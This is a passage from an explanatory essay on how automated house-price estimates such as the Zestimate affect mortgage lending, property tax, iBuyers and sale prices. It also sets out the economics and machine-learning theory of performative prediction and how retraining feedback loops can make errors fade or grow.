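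The recent growth in waivers has been among buyers with smaller deposits. In 2025 the maximum loan-to-value ratio for a purchase waiver rose from 80 to 90 percent, according to Independent Banker's *FHFA updates enable faster, fairer mortgages*. The Appraisal Institute's *Putting Fannie Mae’s $3 Billion Appraisal Savings Estimate in Context* (2026) reports that by March 2026 waivers covered about 9 percent of Fannie Mae's purchase loans with ratios between 80 and 90 percent, up from about 2 percent a year earlier. Federal regulators now also let lenders use a simpler evaluation instead of an appraisal on mortgages of up to $400,000, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress.

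If the automated check wrongly rejects a sound price, the borrower pays for an ordinary appraisal, which Fannie Mae puts at about $550. Wrongly accepting an inflated price does more harm, because the buyer overpays, the loan has less collateral than recorded, and the price becomes a comparable sale without an appraiser having checked it. Some of the price increases that Zestimates cause could therefore enter the sales data more easily. Skipping the appraisal removes only a modest safeguard, though, since 92 percent of appraisals came in at or above the contract price.

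So far, relying on AVMs instead of appraisals doesn't seem to have increased the agencies' defaults. Brown and Engler cite a comparison of similar loans in which those that relied on Freddie Mac's AVM had a 9.6 percent lower default rate than those with an appraisal. Milliman (2026), an actuarial firm, notes that appraisal waivers require stricter credit standards, so the borrowers may account for some of the difference. A federal rule in force since October 2025 sets quality-control standards for lenders' AVMs, according to Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025).

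### Borrowing against a home

AVMs have more influence in home-equity lending, where owners borrow against a house they already have. These loans have no contract price to check, so the model's estimate often sets the loan limit directly. AVMs valued 43 percent of these loans in 2023, up from 22 percent in 2020, according to *2023 HELOC and Home Equity Origination Volume by Valuation Method*, a summary of a Mortgage Bankers Association survey. The share valued by full appraisal fell from 36 percent in 2019 to 22 percent in 2023. A lender's guide, *Do You Need an Appraisal for a HELOC?*, quotes the association's 2024 figures as 47 percent for AVMs and 24 percent for full appraisals. The guide puts the cost of an AVM at $20 to $30, against $300 to $500 for an appraiser's visit.

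Lenders typically cap the first mortgage and the new loan together at 80 to 85 percent of the home's value. With an 80 percent cap, an owner whose house is worth $300,000 can have up to $240,000 in total debt, so one who still owes $180,000 can borrow $60,000 more. If the model's estimate is 5 percent too low, at $285,000, the limit on total debt drops to $228,000 and the new loan to $48,000. The 5 percent error cuts the owner's available credit by 20 percent because the existing debt stays the same, and the percentage cut is larger for owners who owe more.

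An overestimate of 5 percent would raise the credit line to $72,000. If the house later has to be sold, the proceeds may not cover the debt, a risk the owner and the lender share. The credit line doesn't enter the sales data directly, because no house has been sold. Its effect on prices is slower and harder to trace. For example, an owner who cannot borrow enough because the estimate was too low may put off replacing the roof and later sell for less.

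### Why uncertainty costs credit

A valuation doesn't have to be too low on average to reduce lending. It only has to be imprecise. Suppose two houses each have a contract price of $300,000. Valuations of the first come out at $290,000 or $310,000 with equal probability, and valuations of the second at $270,000 or $330,000. Both average $300,000. But the lender ignores the part above the price, so the average value it can lend on is $295,000 for the first house and $285,000 for the second. At 80 percent, that is a difference of $8,000 in the average loan. If valuation errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then

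$$E[\min(p, z)] = p - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx p - 0.4\,\sigma$$

so the expected shortfall grows in proportion to the size of the errors.

Jiang and Zhang (2025), in *Collateral value uncertainty and mortgage credit provision*, found this pattern in US mortgages. When a house's value was uncertain, lenders were more likely to reject the loan, charged a higher rate, and lent less relative to the price. In an earlier version of the paper, Jiang and Zhang noted that these houses tend to be older and less standardised, and that their appraisals stray further from sale prices. Lenders are less sure of getting their money back if they have to seize and sell such a house, which mainly raises the interest rate. Uncertain appraisals also mean that the lending limit restricts the loan more often, which in the earlier version explains most of the smaller loans and failed applications.

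The second effect, the one in the formula, applies to models as well as to people. Where an AVM makes larger errors, as several studies find in majority-Black neighbourhoods, lenders who rely on its estimates would lend less even if the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Buyers with smaller loans cannot bid as much, which would lower prices even for owners who never applied for a loan. More precise estimates would help such a neighbourhood even if their average stayed the same.

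### Property tax

Local tax offices have to value every home, including the great majority that did not sell that year, so they use mass assessment, fitting a model to recent sales and applying it to the whole tax roll. The owner's bill is the tax rate multiplied by the assessed value. Equitable Growth's *Misvaluations in local property tax assessments cause the tax burden to fall* gives the example of a home worth $200,000 in a town with a 1 percent tax. The owner should pay $2,000, but pays $3,000 if the office assesses the home at $300,000.

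In that example the town collects an extra $1,000. Many local governments instead decide how much revenue they need and set the rate to match, so assessing one home too high lowers the tax on the others. Suppose a town of two homes, each worth $200,000, needs $4,000. With correct assessments the rate is 1 percent and each owner pays $2,000. If the office assesses the first home at $300,000, the total roll is $500,000, the rate falls to 0.8 percent, and the owners pay $2,400 and $1,600. The error shifts $400 of tax from the second owner to the first, an externality that arises without either of them buying, selling or looking anything up.

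Cheaper homes tend to be taxed at a higher share of their value because assessment models average over differences that the records leave out. Suppose identical houses sell for $240,000 beside a park and $160,000 beside a motorway. A model that uses floor area and bathrooms but not the street assesses them all at $200,000. At a 1 percent tax rate, every owner pays $2,000, which is 0.83 percent of a home's value beside the park and 1.25 percent beside the motorway. A leaking roof or old kitchen that isn't in the records has the same effect.

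Comparisons of assessments with sale prices can exaggerate this pattern. When a seller in a hurry accepts a low price, an accurate assessment of the house looks too high. Sorting homes by sale price puts these sales in the cheap group, which then appears over-assessed even if the tax office has made no systematic mistake. Comparing whole neighbourhoods reduces this problem because unusually high and low sale prices largely average out.

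*The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2022) found that Black and Hispanic residents bear a 10 to 13 percent higher tax burden than others for the same public services, holding the taxing jurisdiction and tax rate fixed. The working-paper version covers 118 million homes. Just over half of the disparity arises between neighbourhoods, because assessments respond less to neighbourhood attributes than market prices do. Appeals against assessments also contribute, because owners' behaviour and the outcomes both differ by race. The Minneapolis Fed's *Yet another source of inequality* puts the average cost at $300 to $390 a year.

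Avenancio-León and Howard argue that tax assessments reflect a neighbourhood's lower prices too weakly, and that a model that followed local sales more closely would reduce the unfair part of the bill. The usual worry about house-price models is the reverse. In other uses, estimates that follow local sales closely spread one sale's price to neighbouring homes. Limiting how fast assessments can rise is a blunter remedy. *Assessment Caps and the Racial Assessment Gap* (2022), by the same researchers, found smaller racial gaps where such caps exist, especially in low-income and heavily minority neighbourhoods, even though caps make assessments follow market values less closely.

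An error in a home's tax assessment can affect its sale price because buyers may offer less if they expect a higher tax bill. Suppose a $200,000 home is assessed $100,000 too high, which adds $1,000 a year to the tax bill. A buyer who expects to pay the extra tax indefinitely, and who discounts future costs at 5 percent, should offer $1,000 / 0.05 = $20,000 less, so the home would sell for $180,000. The reliance α is then −$20,000 / $100,000 = −0.2, whereas Malik and Manzoor found about +0.15 for the Zestimate. The −0.2 is theoretical and assumes the buyer studies the tax bill and expects the error to last. Many buyers do neither, in which case the price would fall by less.

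If the office later revalues the home from its $180,000 sale, the excess tax disappears. The buyer has then had a discount for tax they won't owe, and the seller has borne the whole cost of the mistake. Part of the racial gap can also disappear after a sale. A buyer may be able to remove the part that comes from appeals by appealing, but the part that comes from a neighbourhood's assessments stays with the house and can lower its price. Zillow includes tax assessments among its inputs, so an excessive assessment could raise the Zestimate while the tax bill lowers the sale price.

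### Companies that buy at the estimate

Instant-offer firms, or iBuyers, use an AVM to make a cash offer within hours, then resell the house on the ordinary market. *Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) studied Opendoor, Offerpad, RedfinNow and Zillow Offers. In Phoenix, the firms' share of sales grew from under 1 percent in 2015 to about 6 percent in 2018. They earned a gross spread of about 5 percent between purchase and sale prices, and resold about half of their homes within three months and three quarters within six.

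Most of the spread came from buying cheaply. The firms paid 3.6 percent less than other buyers did for similar homes in the same zip code at the same time, so the average seller received about $9,000 less. They also charged fees at least comparable to an estate agent's. In return, sellers avoided the roughly 90-day wait for a listed house to sell.

Suppose a firm's model estimates two houses at $250,000 each, and the firm offers $241,000 for both. One has a damp problem and is worth $235,000, and the other has a good view and is worth $265,000. The owner of the damp house accepts. The owner of the house with the view lists it instead, but if they have to move next month for a new job, they may take the offer and lose $24,000. Economists call the firm's side of this problem adverse selection. Its model's estimates can be right on average across all houses and still be too high for the ones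 it buys.

Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers bought none of the quarter of homes that were hardest for a standard model to price, even in cities where they operated, and that they also avoided homes that were slow to sell. The homes' recorded features, zip code and quarter of sale explained over 80 percent of the variation in iBuyers' prices, compared with 68 percent in other sales. Some of that difference must come from the choice of easier houses, so it is only moderate evidence that the firms follow their models closely. Owners can therefore get a quick sale from an iBuyer mainly when their home would have sold quickly anyway, and owners of unusual houses get no offer at all.

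An iBuyer's purchase enters the public record like any other sale, although its price started as a model's estimate. If an iBuyer bought a $250,000 house at the average discount, and the sale was one of five comparables for a neighbour's house, it would lower the comparables' average price by $1,800, unless the provider filtered such sales out. The resale a few months later adds a second, higher price to the record. Buchak and colleagues also found that prices rose and homes sold faster after iBuyers entered a market, even in transactions without them. Their theoretical model of buyers and sellers searching for each other reproduces both effects without any retraining of price models, so these effects are not evidence that algorithms were learning from prices they had helped set.

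Zillow closed its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, in November 2021, and management blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Redfin later closed RedfinNow, while Opendoor and Offerpad kept operating. These firms' profits depend on estimating what a house will sell for when they resell it, which is harder than estimating what it is worth today. If a firm's gross spread is 5 percent, a 5 percent fall in a city's prices between purchase and resale eliminates the margin on every house it holds there.

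Zillow's losses before the closure could have come partly from a feedback loop on some streets, in which it bid prices up, fed its own purchases back into its model and then bid higher still. Bad forecasts, adverse selection and the cost of holding empty houses would all have produced the same losses. Telling these causes apart would require comparing later estimates in areas where Zillow bought heavily with those in similar areas where it did not. The small market share of iBuyers is another reason for caution about the feedback explanation. If they make 6 percent of purchases, their prices supply on average about 6 percent of the weight in a neighbour's comparables, though more among the standard, quick-selling houses they prefer.

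## The mathematics of predictions that change their target

The feedback loop that may have contributed to Zillow's losses is an example of a problem that economists have discussed for almost a century. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that nobody could forecast the economy with statistics and economic theory alone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) summarise his argument in the survey *Performative Prediction*. When someone with authority and a wide audience publishes an economic forecast, people act on it and change the outcome, whereas a weather forecast does not change the weather. Morgenstern concluded that people's reactions necessarily invalidate economic forecasts.

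A forecast is self-fulfilling if it moves the outcome towards itself, and self-negating if it moves the outcome away. For example, a traffic app's prediction that a road will be empty is self-negating when it leads drivers to fill that road. Zestimates are mildly self-fulfilling, because about 15 percent of a change in the estimate passes into the sale price, according to Malik and Manzoor's figures.

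### When a published forecast can come true

Two replies to Morgenstern's argument appeared in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Herbert Simon studied election forecasts that win or lose votes for the leading candidate. Both studies showed that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it, if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast, meaning without sudden jumps.

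Suppose a house will always sell for between $100,000 and $1 million, and its price changes without jumps as the published estimate changes. The price can't be below an estimate of $100,000 or above an estimate of $1 million. So as the estimate rises from $100,000 to $1 million, the price minus the estimate starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. It must therefore equal zero at some estimate in that range, and that estimate will come true if it is published.

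The argument fails if a small change in the estimate can make the sale price jump. Suppose buyers pay $310,000 whenever the estimate is $300,000 or less, and $290,000 whenever it is higher. Then no estimate can match the sale price, because any estimate up to $300,000 is too low and any higher estimate is too high.

A simple continuous response makes the sale price *p* a weighted average of the underlying value *v* and the estimate *z*, with the reliance α as the weight on the estimate:

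$$p = (1-\alpha)\,v + \alpha z$$

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) uses a linear response of this kind and gives Zillow's estimates as one example of a prediction that affects its target. If the underlying value *v* is $300,000 and α is 0.15, an estimate *z* of $310,000 leads to a price *p* of $301,500. For any α other than 1, setting *p* equal to *z* gives *z* = *v*, so the only estimate that comes true is the underlying value.

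So Morgenstern was wrong that correct public forecasts are always impossible, but the 1954 proofs establish only that a correct forecast exists. They give no practical way to find it, and in the housing case nobody can observe *v*. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when a whole economy trades under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct forecast exists in most self-defeating cases.

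### Retraining on data the model has changed

Machine-learning theory mostly ignored the problem until Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, gave it a formal framework. Standard theory assumes that a model learns from a fixed source of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. Write θ for the model's parameters, such as the prices it assigns to floor area and bathrooms, and *D*(θ) for the distribution of houses and sale prices that results once people see its estimates. The loss ℓ is a penalty for error, for example the squared difference between estimate and price. The risk of a model on some distribution *D* is its average loss there:

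$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,p)\sim D}\left[\ell(\theta; x, p)\right]$$

where *x* stands for the recorded features of a house.

The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if, on the data that it has brought about, no other model would fit better:

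$$\theta_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)), \qquad \theta_{\text{st}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_{\text{st}}))$$

A test of optimality evaluates each rival model on the data that it would itself cause, while a test of stability evaluates all of them on data from the model already in use. A provider can check stability by collecting new sales data and refitting the model. If the parameters stay the same, the model is stable. Checking optimality is much harder, because the provider would have to know how prices would have responded to models it never published.

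Providers normally deal with changing data by retraining. Each new model is the best fit to the data that the last one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_t))$$

Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the parameters change by one unit. γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss around its lowest point, and β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. This β is unrelated to the regression coefficients written with the same letter.

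The condition works because it ensures that retraining brings any two models closer together. If the parameters of two models differ by a distance *d*, the data they bring about differ by at most ε*d*. A shift of that size moves the best-fitting parameters by at most ε*d* × β/γ, so each round of retraining multiplies the gap between the models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, the gap shrinks towards zero and all starting points lead to the same model. Retraining therefore converges if people's response to the model is weak enough, relative to how firmly the data determine the best fit.

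The guarantee depends on every part of the condition. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the loss is linear, so γ is zero, and retraining alternates forever between two extreme models, however weak the response to them is. Zillow says it uses neural networks, whose loss generally lacks the required curvature in their parameters too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that needs weaker assumptions and measures the response to predictions instead of parameters. The theorem helps explain what makes retraining stable, but it doesn't prove that Zillow's retraining of the Zestimate is stable.

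### A single mistake

The linear example shows retraining at its simplest. Keep *v* constant and set each new estimate to the last sale price. The error in the estimate then changes from round *t* to the next as follows:

$$z_{t+1} - v = \alpha\,(z_t - v)$$

A one-off error shrinks by the factor α each round. The table starts with an estimate $10,000 too high for a house with an underlying value of $300,000.

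| Round | Estimate, α = 0.15 | Sale price, α = 0.15 | Estimate, α = 0.7 | Sale price, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $310,000 | $301,500 | $310,000 | $307,000 |
| 2 | $301,500 | $300,225 | $307,000 | $304,900 |
| 3 | $300,225 | $300,034 | $304,900 | $303,430 |
| 4 | $300,034 | $300,005 | $303,430 | $302,401 |

The 0.7 is hypothetical and well above even the 0.5 that Malik and Manzoor's fitted line implies for the cheapest homes. The error in the estimate falls below $100 after three retrainings in the first case and thirteen in the second. If each round were a sale of the same house, this could take decades, so it is more natural to picture a row of identical houses that share one estimate and sell in turn.

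At α = 1, the price always equals the estimate. A house would sell for $310,000 if the model estimated $310,000, and for $500,000 if it estimated $500,000. Every estimate is therefore stable, the measured error is always zero, and sale prices contain no information about the underlying value.

When α is below 1, the same distortion is partial. The $310,000 estimate misses the underlying value by $10,000, but it misses the sale price by only $8,500 at α = 0.15 and by $3,000 at α = 0.7. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) has a related theorem for repeated learning in general, which states that when a model's influence on its own data forms a positive feedback loop, the errors measured on those data tend to zero.

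The linear example fits the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues exactly. With squared error, β and γ are equal and ε is the absolute value of α, so retraining converges if α lies between −1 and 1. If α is negative, the errors alternate between too high and too low. In the property-tax example with α = −0.2, an assessment $10,000 too high lowers the price by $2,000, so the next assessment is $2,000 too low and the one after that is $400 too high. At α = −2 the errors would grow from $10,000 too high to $20,000 too low, then $40,000 too high. An estimate of *v* would still come true, by the 1954 argument, but retraining from any other estimate would move further away from *v*.

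### A mistake at every retraining

Most valuation errors are not one-off. If a model's records omit the park at the end of a street, the model may undervalue the street every time the provider retrains it. Suppose each new estimate is the last sale price minus a fixed amount δ:

$$z_{t+1} = p_t - \delta$$

With α at 0.7 and δ at $10,000, an estimate that starts at the underlying value is $10,000 too low after one retraining, which lowers the sale price by $7,000. The next estimate is $10,000 below that price, or $17,000 too low, and the one after it $21,900 too low. The steps get smaller, and the estimate and the price settle at

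$$z = v - \frac{\delta}{1-\alpha}, \qquad p = v - \frac{\alpha\,\delta}{1-\alpha}$$

The difference between them is always δ.

| Reliance α | Estimate below underlying value | Sale price below underlying value | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 0.15 | $11,765 | $1,765 | $10,000 |
| 0.5 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.7 | $33,333 | $23,333 | $10,000 |

Sellers lose $1,765 each when reliance (α) is 0.15 and $23,333 each when it is 0.7. The second loss is more than twice the measured error, but the provider's accuracy figures do not distinguish the two cases. At α = 1, the estimate would never settle, falling by another $10,000 every round.

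These illustrations rest on strong assumptions. The underlying value, the reliance and δ stay constant, and the model learns only from the last price of the same kind of house. Buyers and sellers don't learn to distrust the estimate, and the provider doesn't correct the model, although an error of $10,000 that always has the same sign should be easy to find. Adding $10,000 to each new estimate would bring back the earlier case, in which the accumulated error fades. Because this correction would reduce the error, the settled estimate isn't performatively stable in the strict sense, unless the provider's type of model rules out the correction.

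A provider that checks only overall accuracy may still overlook the error. If the model undervalues some streets and overvalues others by the same amount, the average error is zero. The provider also can't tell from the median size of the errors that each street's errors always have the same sign.

The provider also cannot simply calculate the underlying value from its records. Suppose a house with an estimate of $310,000 sells for $301,500. The underlying value could be $301,500 with no reliance on the estimate, $300,000 with a reliance of 0.15, or about $281,700 with a reliance of 0.7. More sales may not help. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if a model always gives the same estimate for the same features, sales data cannot in general separate the effect of the features from the effect of the estimate, even when the records include the estimates. The two effects can be separated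 if the estimates vary in some way unrelated to the houses, as they did by accident when Zillow revised its estimates in 2019. Certain assumptions about the form of the two effects can also be enough.

### Learning and steering

In the linear example, the stable estimate and the optimal one are both *v* whenever α is not 1. They differ when the forecast also affects how predictable the outcome is. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same numbers can describe house sales. Suppose that without a published forecast, 70 percent of renovated houses and 30 percent of unrenovated ones sell within a month. Publishing a forecast shifts the true chance by a tenth of the difference between the forecast and 50 percent.

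Forecasting a 70 percent chance that a renovated house sells within a month raises that chance to 72 percent. Retraining on the new sales gives a forecast of 72 percent, which raises the chance to 72.2 percent. Further retraining leads to a stable forecast of about 72.2 percent, which matches the outcomes. However, a forecast of 75 percent has the lowest average squared error, even though only 72.5 percent of renovated houses then sell within a month. The higher forecast makes the outcomes slightly more one-sided and so easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the mismatch adds.

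Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of lowering performative risk. For any earlier model φ,

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \left[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\right]$$

A provider lowers the first term by learning, or fitting the data it already has, and the second by steering, or changing people's behaviour so that the model's forecasts fit better. Both count equally towards performative optimality. Because performative optimality is a standard of accuracy, an "optimal" house-price model could still make some owners poorer.

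### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Forecasts are calibrated if, among cases given the same forecast, the average outcome equals that forecast. For example, homes estimated at $300,000 should sell for $300,000 on average. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however the forecasts affect outcomes, as long as outcomes stay within fixed limits. Unlike the 1954 proofs, this proof gives a method for finding the forecasts and does not require outcomes to respond continuously to them.

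When a small change in the estimate can make prices jump, the forecaster may have to randomise. If buyers pay $310,000 when the estimate is $300,000 or less and $290,000 when it is higher, a provider could publish $300,000 half the time and $300,001 the other half. Prices would average $300,000, almost exactly the average estimate. Checking the two estimates separately would reveal errors of about $10,000 each, but Perdomo's guarantee covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

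Calibration of this kind can be useless. In Perdomo's example, the true chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and one point below when it is higher. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50 percent and slightly more is calibrated, since the event happens half the time. But the average squared error of these forecasts is 0.25, the same as the variance of the outcome, so they explain none of the variation in it. If the forecaster had announced 0 percent, the true chance would have been 1 percent and the average squared error only 0.01. The calibrated forecasts have practically the highest performative risk possible, yet they are stable, because no other forecast does better on the data they produce.

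This proves that calibration can fail as a standard, but not how often it does. In the example, the event's probability moves almost one for one with the forecast, whereas measurements show that house prices depend far less on estimates. The failure is different in the linear example at α = 1, where the estimates explain all of the variation in sale prices but may contain no information about underlying values.

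### Performative power

How much a provider can steer depends on how many people follow its forecasts and how closely. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure this by the largest average change that a firm could cause in a population through some set of actions. For *N* homes and their sale prices, the performative power is

$$P = \sup_{f \in F}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\,\left|\,p_i(f) - p_i\,\right|$$

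where *F* is the set of changes the firm could make to its model, *pᵢ* is the current price of home *i*, and *pᵢ*(*f*) is its price after the change *f*. If Zillow could shift any estimate by up to $20,000, and reliance were 0.15 everywhere, its performative power over sale prices would be $3,000 per home. The figure depends on the set of changes considered, so it means little without that set. On the other hand, the measured effect of any single change, such as a past revision of the model, gives a lower bound.

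Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's performative power, *P*, limits how much it can gain from steering. A model fitted to past data in the ordinary way has a performative risk at most 4*LP* above the optimum, where *L* is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. A firm with no performative power can only learn, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price.

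Competition reduces performative power. In a model by Hardt and colleagues in which people change their own features to win a favourable decision, two firms with interchangeable services are enough to reduce it to zero. That result probably doesn't apply to house prices, because it depends on people leaving a firm that treats them worse. An owner can't choose which websites publish an estimate of their home, and buyers can look at all of them. Housing is closer to a simpler case in which people split evenly among several firms and each person follows only one. Each firm's power is then a fraction of a monopolist's, but if all the firms changed their forecasts in the same direction, their effects would add up. Rival house-price models might move together in this way without any agreement, because they learn from many of the same sales.

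### What the theory leaves out

The basic framework assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whichever models came before it. House prices don't fit this assumption, because last year's sales, which last year's estimates may have influenced, remain among this year's comparables. The framework also doesn't specify how long people take to respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that traffic may adjust to new forecasts within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn how to respond to a new model. It describes extensions in which the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model.

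Evidence on real responses to predictions is scarce. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that deployed a series of models and recorded the data that resulted from each. Researchers instead test their methods on invented data, or on real datasets to which they add an invented response.

The most important omission for neighbourhoods is the effect of one house's estimate on another house's price. *D*(θ) can include this effect in principle, because it describes all sales together, but the versions simple enough to estimate usually assume that a forecast affects only the case it is about. Kehrenberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school that gives extra help to pupils whom a model rates as likely to drop out. Because the school's resources are limited, one pupil's rating can reduce the help another pupil receives. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave such spillovers to future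 work, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention one extension that includes network effects. Measurements of performative power can also miss spillovers, since the method that Hardt and colleagues propose for online platforms assumes that what one viewer sees does not affect what another viewer does.

The linear example can illustrate a spillover between homes. As before, a $10,000 overestimate at a reliance of 0.15 adds $1,500 to the first sale price and, with five comparables per estimate, $300 to each neighbour's estimate. Suppose fifty homes have that sale as a comparable, and five of them sell in the following year. Each sells for $45 more, so the five buyers together pay an extra $225, the same as the second-round excess when the error stayed with one house. The total fades at the same rate, but the cost now falls on people who had no part in the first sale. The other forty-five homes don't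 sell, and their estimates are still $300 too high.

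## Whether errors fade or grow as the model retrains

In the linear example, a one-off error fades because people give the estimate a small, constant weight and the model makes no new mistakes. Studies of models like Zillow's reach different conclusions largely because they treat that weight differently. Fu and colleagues hold it constant and find that errors fade. Malik and Manzoor let it rise with the model's apparent accuracy and find that the estimates can come to determine prices completely. *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* (Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that homes never sell for less than the estimate and concludes that errors in either direction push prices up.

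### A simulated error in 10,000 homes

Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 comparable homes that, without any estimates, would be listed at 102 and sell for 100. About five homes came onto the market each week. All estimates started at 100. In week 21, the researchers added a random amount to every estimate, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10.

Suppose a home's estimate, asking price and sale price all start at 100, and the estimate then rises to 120. The owner asks 0.733 points more for each extra point of the estimate, which brings the asking price to about 114.7. The model then raises the estimate by 0.565 points for each extra point of the asking price, to 128.3. The buyer pays 0.081 points more for each extra point of the new estimate, so the home sells for 102.3.

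Each week, the new estimate for unlisted homes is the average of asking prices (scaled down by 100/102) and sale prices. The home above contributes 114.4 through its asking price and 102.3 through its sale price. The original error of 20 therefore shrinks to between 2.3 and 14.4, depending on the mix of asking and sale prices, and shrinks further with each update. Prices returned to their starting level after about 60 weeks. When the researchers instead raised a single week's sale prices by 20 percent on average, the recovery took about 20 weeks.

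The estimate recovers because the combined effect of a full pass through the loop is below one, at most about 0.72. Even with the asking-price effect at the top of its confidence interval, 0.82, the combined effect would be about 0.80, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. Fu and colleagues explain the recovery mainly by the fact that each separate effect is below one. That is not quite enough, because the estimate in the example first moves further from the truth, from 120 to 128.3.

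The other reason is that averaging largely cancels opposite errors, such as one home's estimate being 20 too high and another's 20 too low, before they affect neighbouring homes. When the researchers added errors that averaged zero, average prices did not change significantly. An error has much effect only if many comparable homes share it.

Zillow may also limit the damage by hiding some estimates. Fu and colleagues found that Zestimates were more often missing when the pre-listing estimate had been far from the asking price. In a version of the simulation that hid estimates more than 20 points from the asking price, sale prices rose much less and asking prices recovered faster.

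The 60-week figure is less certain than the recovery itself. The simulated model uses only the previous week's prices, while the real one probably uses several months of prices. A longer window dilutes a brief shock but also keeps it in the average for longer.

### The pandemic as a test

Fu and colleagues used the US declaration of a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020 to look for the same pattern in real prices. Owners who listed their homes in the four weeks before the declaration had already set their asking prices. If such a home went under contract afterwards, an unusual gap between its sale and asking prices probably reflected a sudden change in demand.

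The researchers adjusted the ratio of sale price to asking price for month and for features of the home and zip code. They did the same for 2019 sales and treated the difference between the two as the zip code's shock. The adjustment is meant to remove lasting changes, such as a new taste for larger homes. They put zip codes where the ratio rose by more than one percentage point in the positive group and those where it fell by more than one point in the negative group.

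They then compared later listings in the two groups. If feedback sustained the shock, the gap between the groups should have persisted or widened. The table gives the gap in percent, with standard errors in brackets.

| Month of listing, 2020 | Estimate before listing | Asking price | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | 5.6 (3.2) | 1.6 (3.2) | −1.5 (2.9) |
| May–June | 4.8 (2.3) | 4.3 (1.8) | 4.7 (1.7) |
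| July–August | 4.5 (2.4) | 4.9 (2.2) | 2.7 (2.4) |
| September–October | 2.1 (2.5) | 2.7 (2.5) | 1.7 (2.3) |
| November–December | 4.0 (3.2) | 2.3 (2.9) | −2.7 (2.8) |

Sale prices give the clearest evidence that the gap fades. Their 95 percent interval for November and December runs from about −8 to 3 percent, which excludes the 4.7 percent gap of May and June. The estimates are less conclusive because their year-end gap of 4.0 percent, though no longer statistically significant, is hardly smaller than in spring, and its interval extends to 10 percent. The estimates after listing also showed a gap of 4.2 percent in July and August 2019, before the pandemic, so some of the movement may be unrelated to the shock.

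The test has no comparison group of places without Zestimates. A temporary change in demand would fade even if nobody looked at the estimates, and feedback could have slowed the recovery without preventing it. The results are therefore decent evidence against a feedback loop that makes shocks grow, but they cannot measure a weaker loop.

### How overconfidence can feed reliance

The simulation assumes that people rely on the estimate to the same degree, however accurate the model appears. Malik and Manzoor instead assume that people weigh the estimate against their own valuation according to how accurate each seems. They also assume that people know the typical error of their own valuations but have to trust the provider's figure for the model's error, which comes from comparing estimates with sale prices.

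Write σ*ₑ* for the typical error of people's own valuations, σ*_z* for the model's true error and σ̂*_z* for its measured error, all as standard deviations. The model groups similar homes and values each at the average of *n* recent sales in its group. Its true error has three sources:

$$\sigma_z^2(\alpha) \approx \sigma_{\text{change}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{omitted}}^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{c\,\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

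The first is the change in values since the last training, the second is the effect of features the model leaves out, and the third is chance variation in the *n* sale prices. The constant *c* is the share of the variance in people's valuations that remains in sale prices after bargaining. In the simplest version of the model, it is 1/6.

Malik and Manzoor conclude that publishing estimates always increases the true error, but this appears to rest on a sign error. The last term in the formula shrinks as the reliance α rises, but grows in their next equation. The formula also omits a factor of 1/(1 − α²/*n*), which increases the error because mistakes in the estimates enter the sale prices the model learns from. With 100 sales in a group, this factor adds at most about 1 percent to the variance, so the true error hardly changes in their model.

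The measured error changes far more, because the sale prices used to check the model have moved towards its estimates:

$$\hat\sigma_z^2(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)^2\left[\sigma_z^2(\alpha) + c\,\sigma_e^2\right]$$

Without any reliance, the measured error is slightly larger than the true one, since sale prices are themselves noisy. At full reliance it is zero. People choose their reliance from the measured error:

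$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_e^2 + \hat\sigma_z^2}$$

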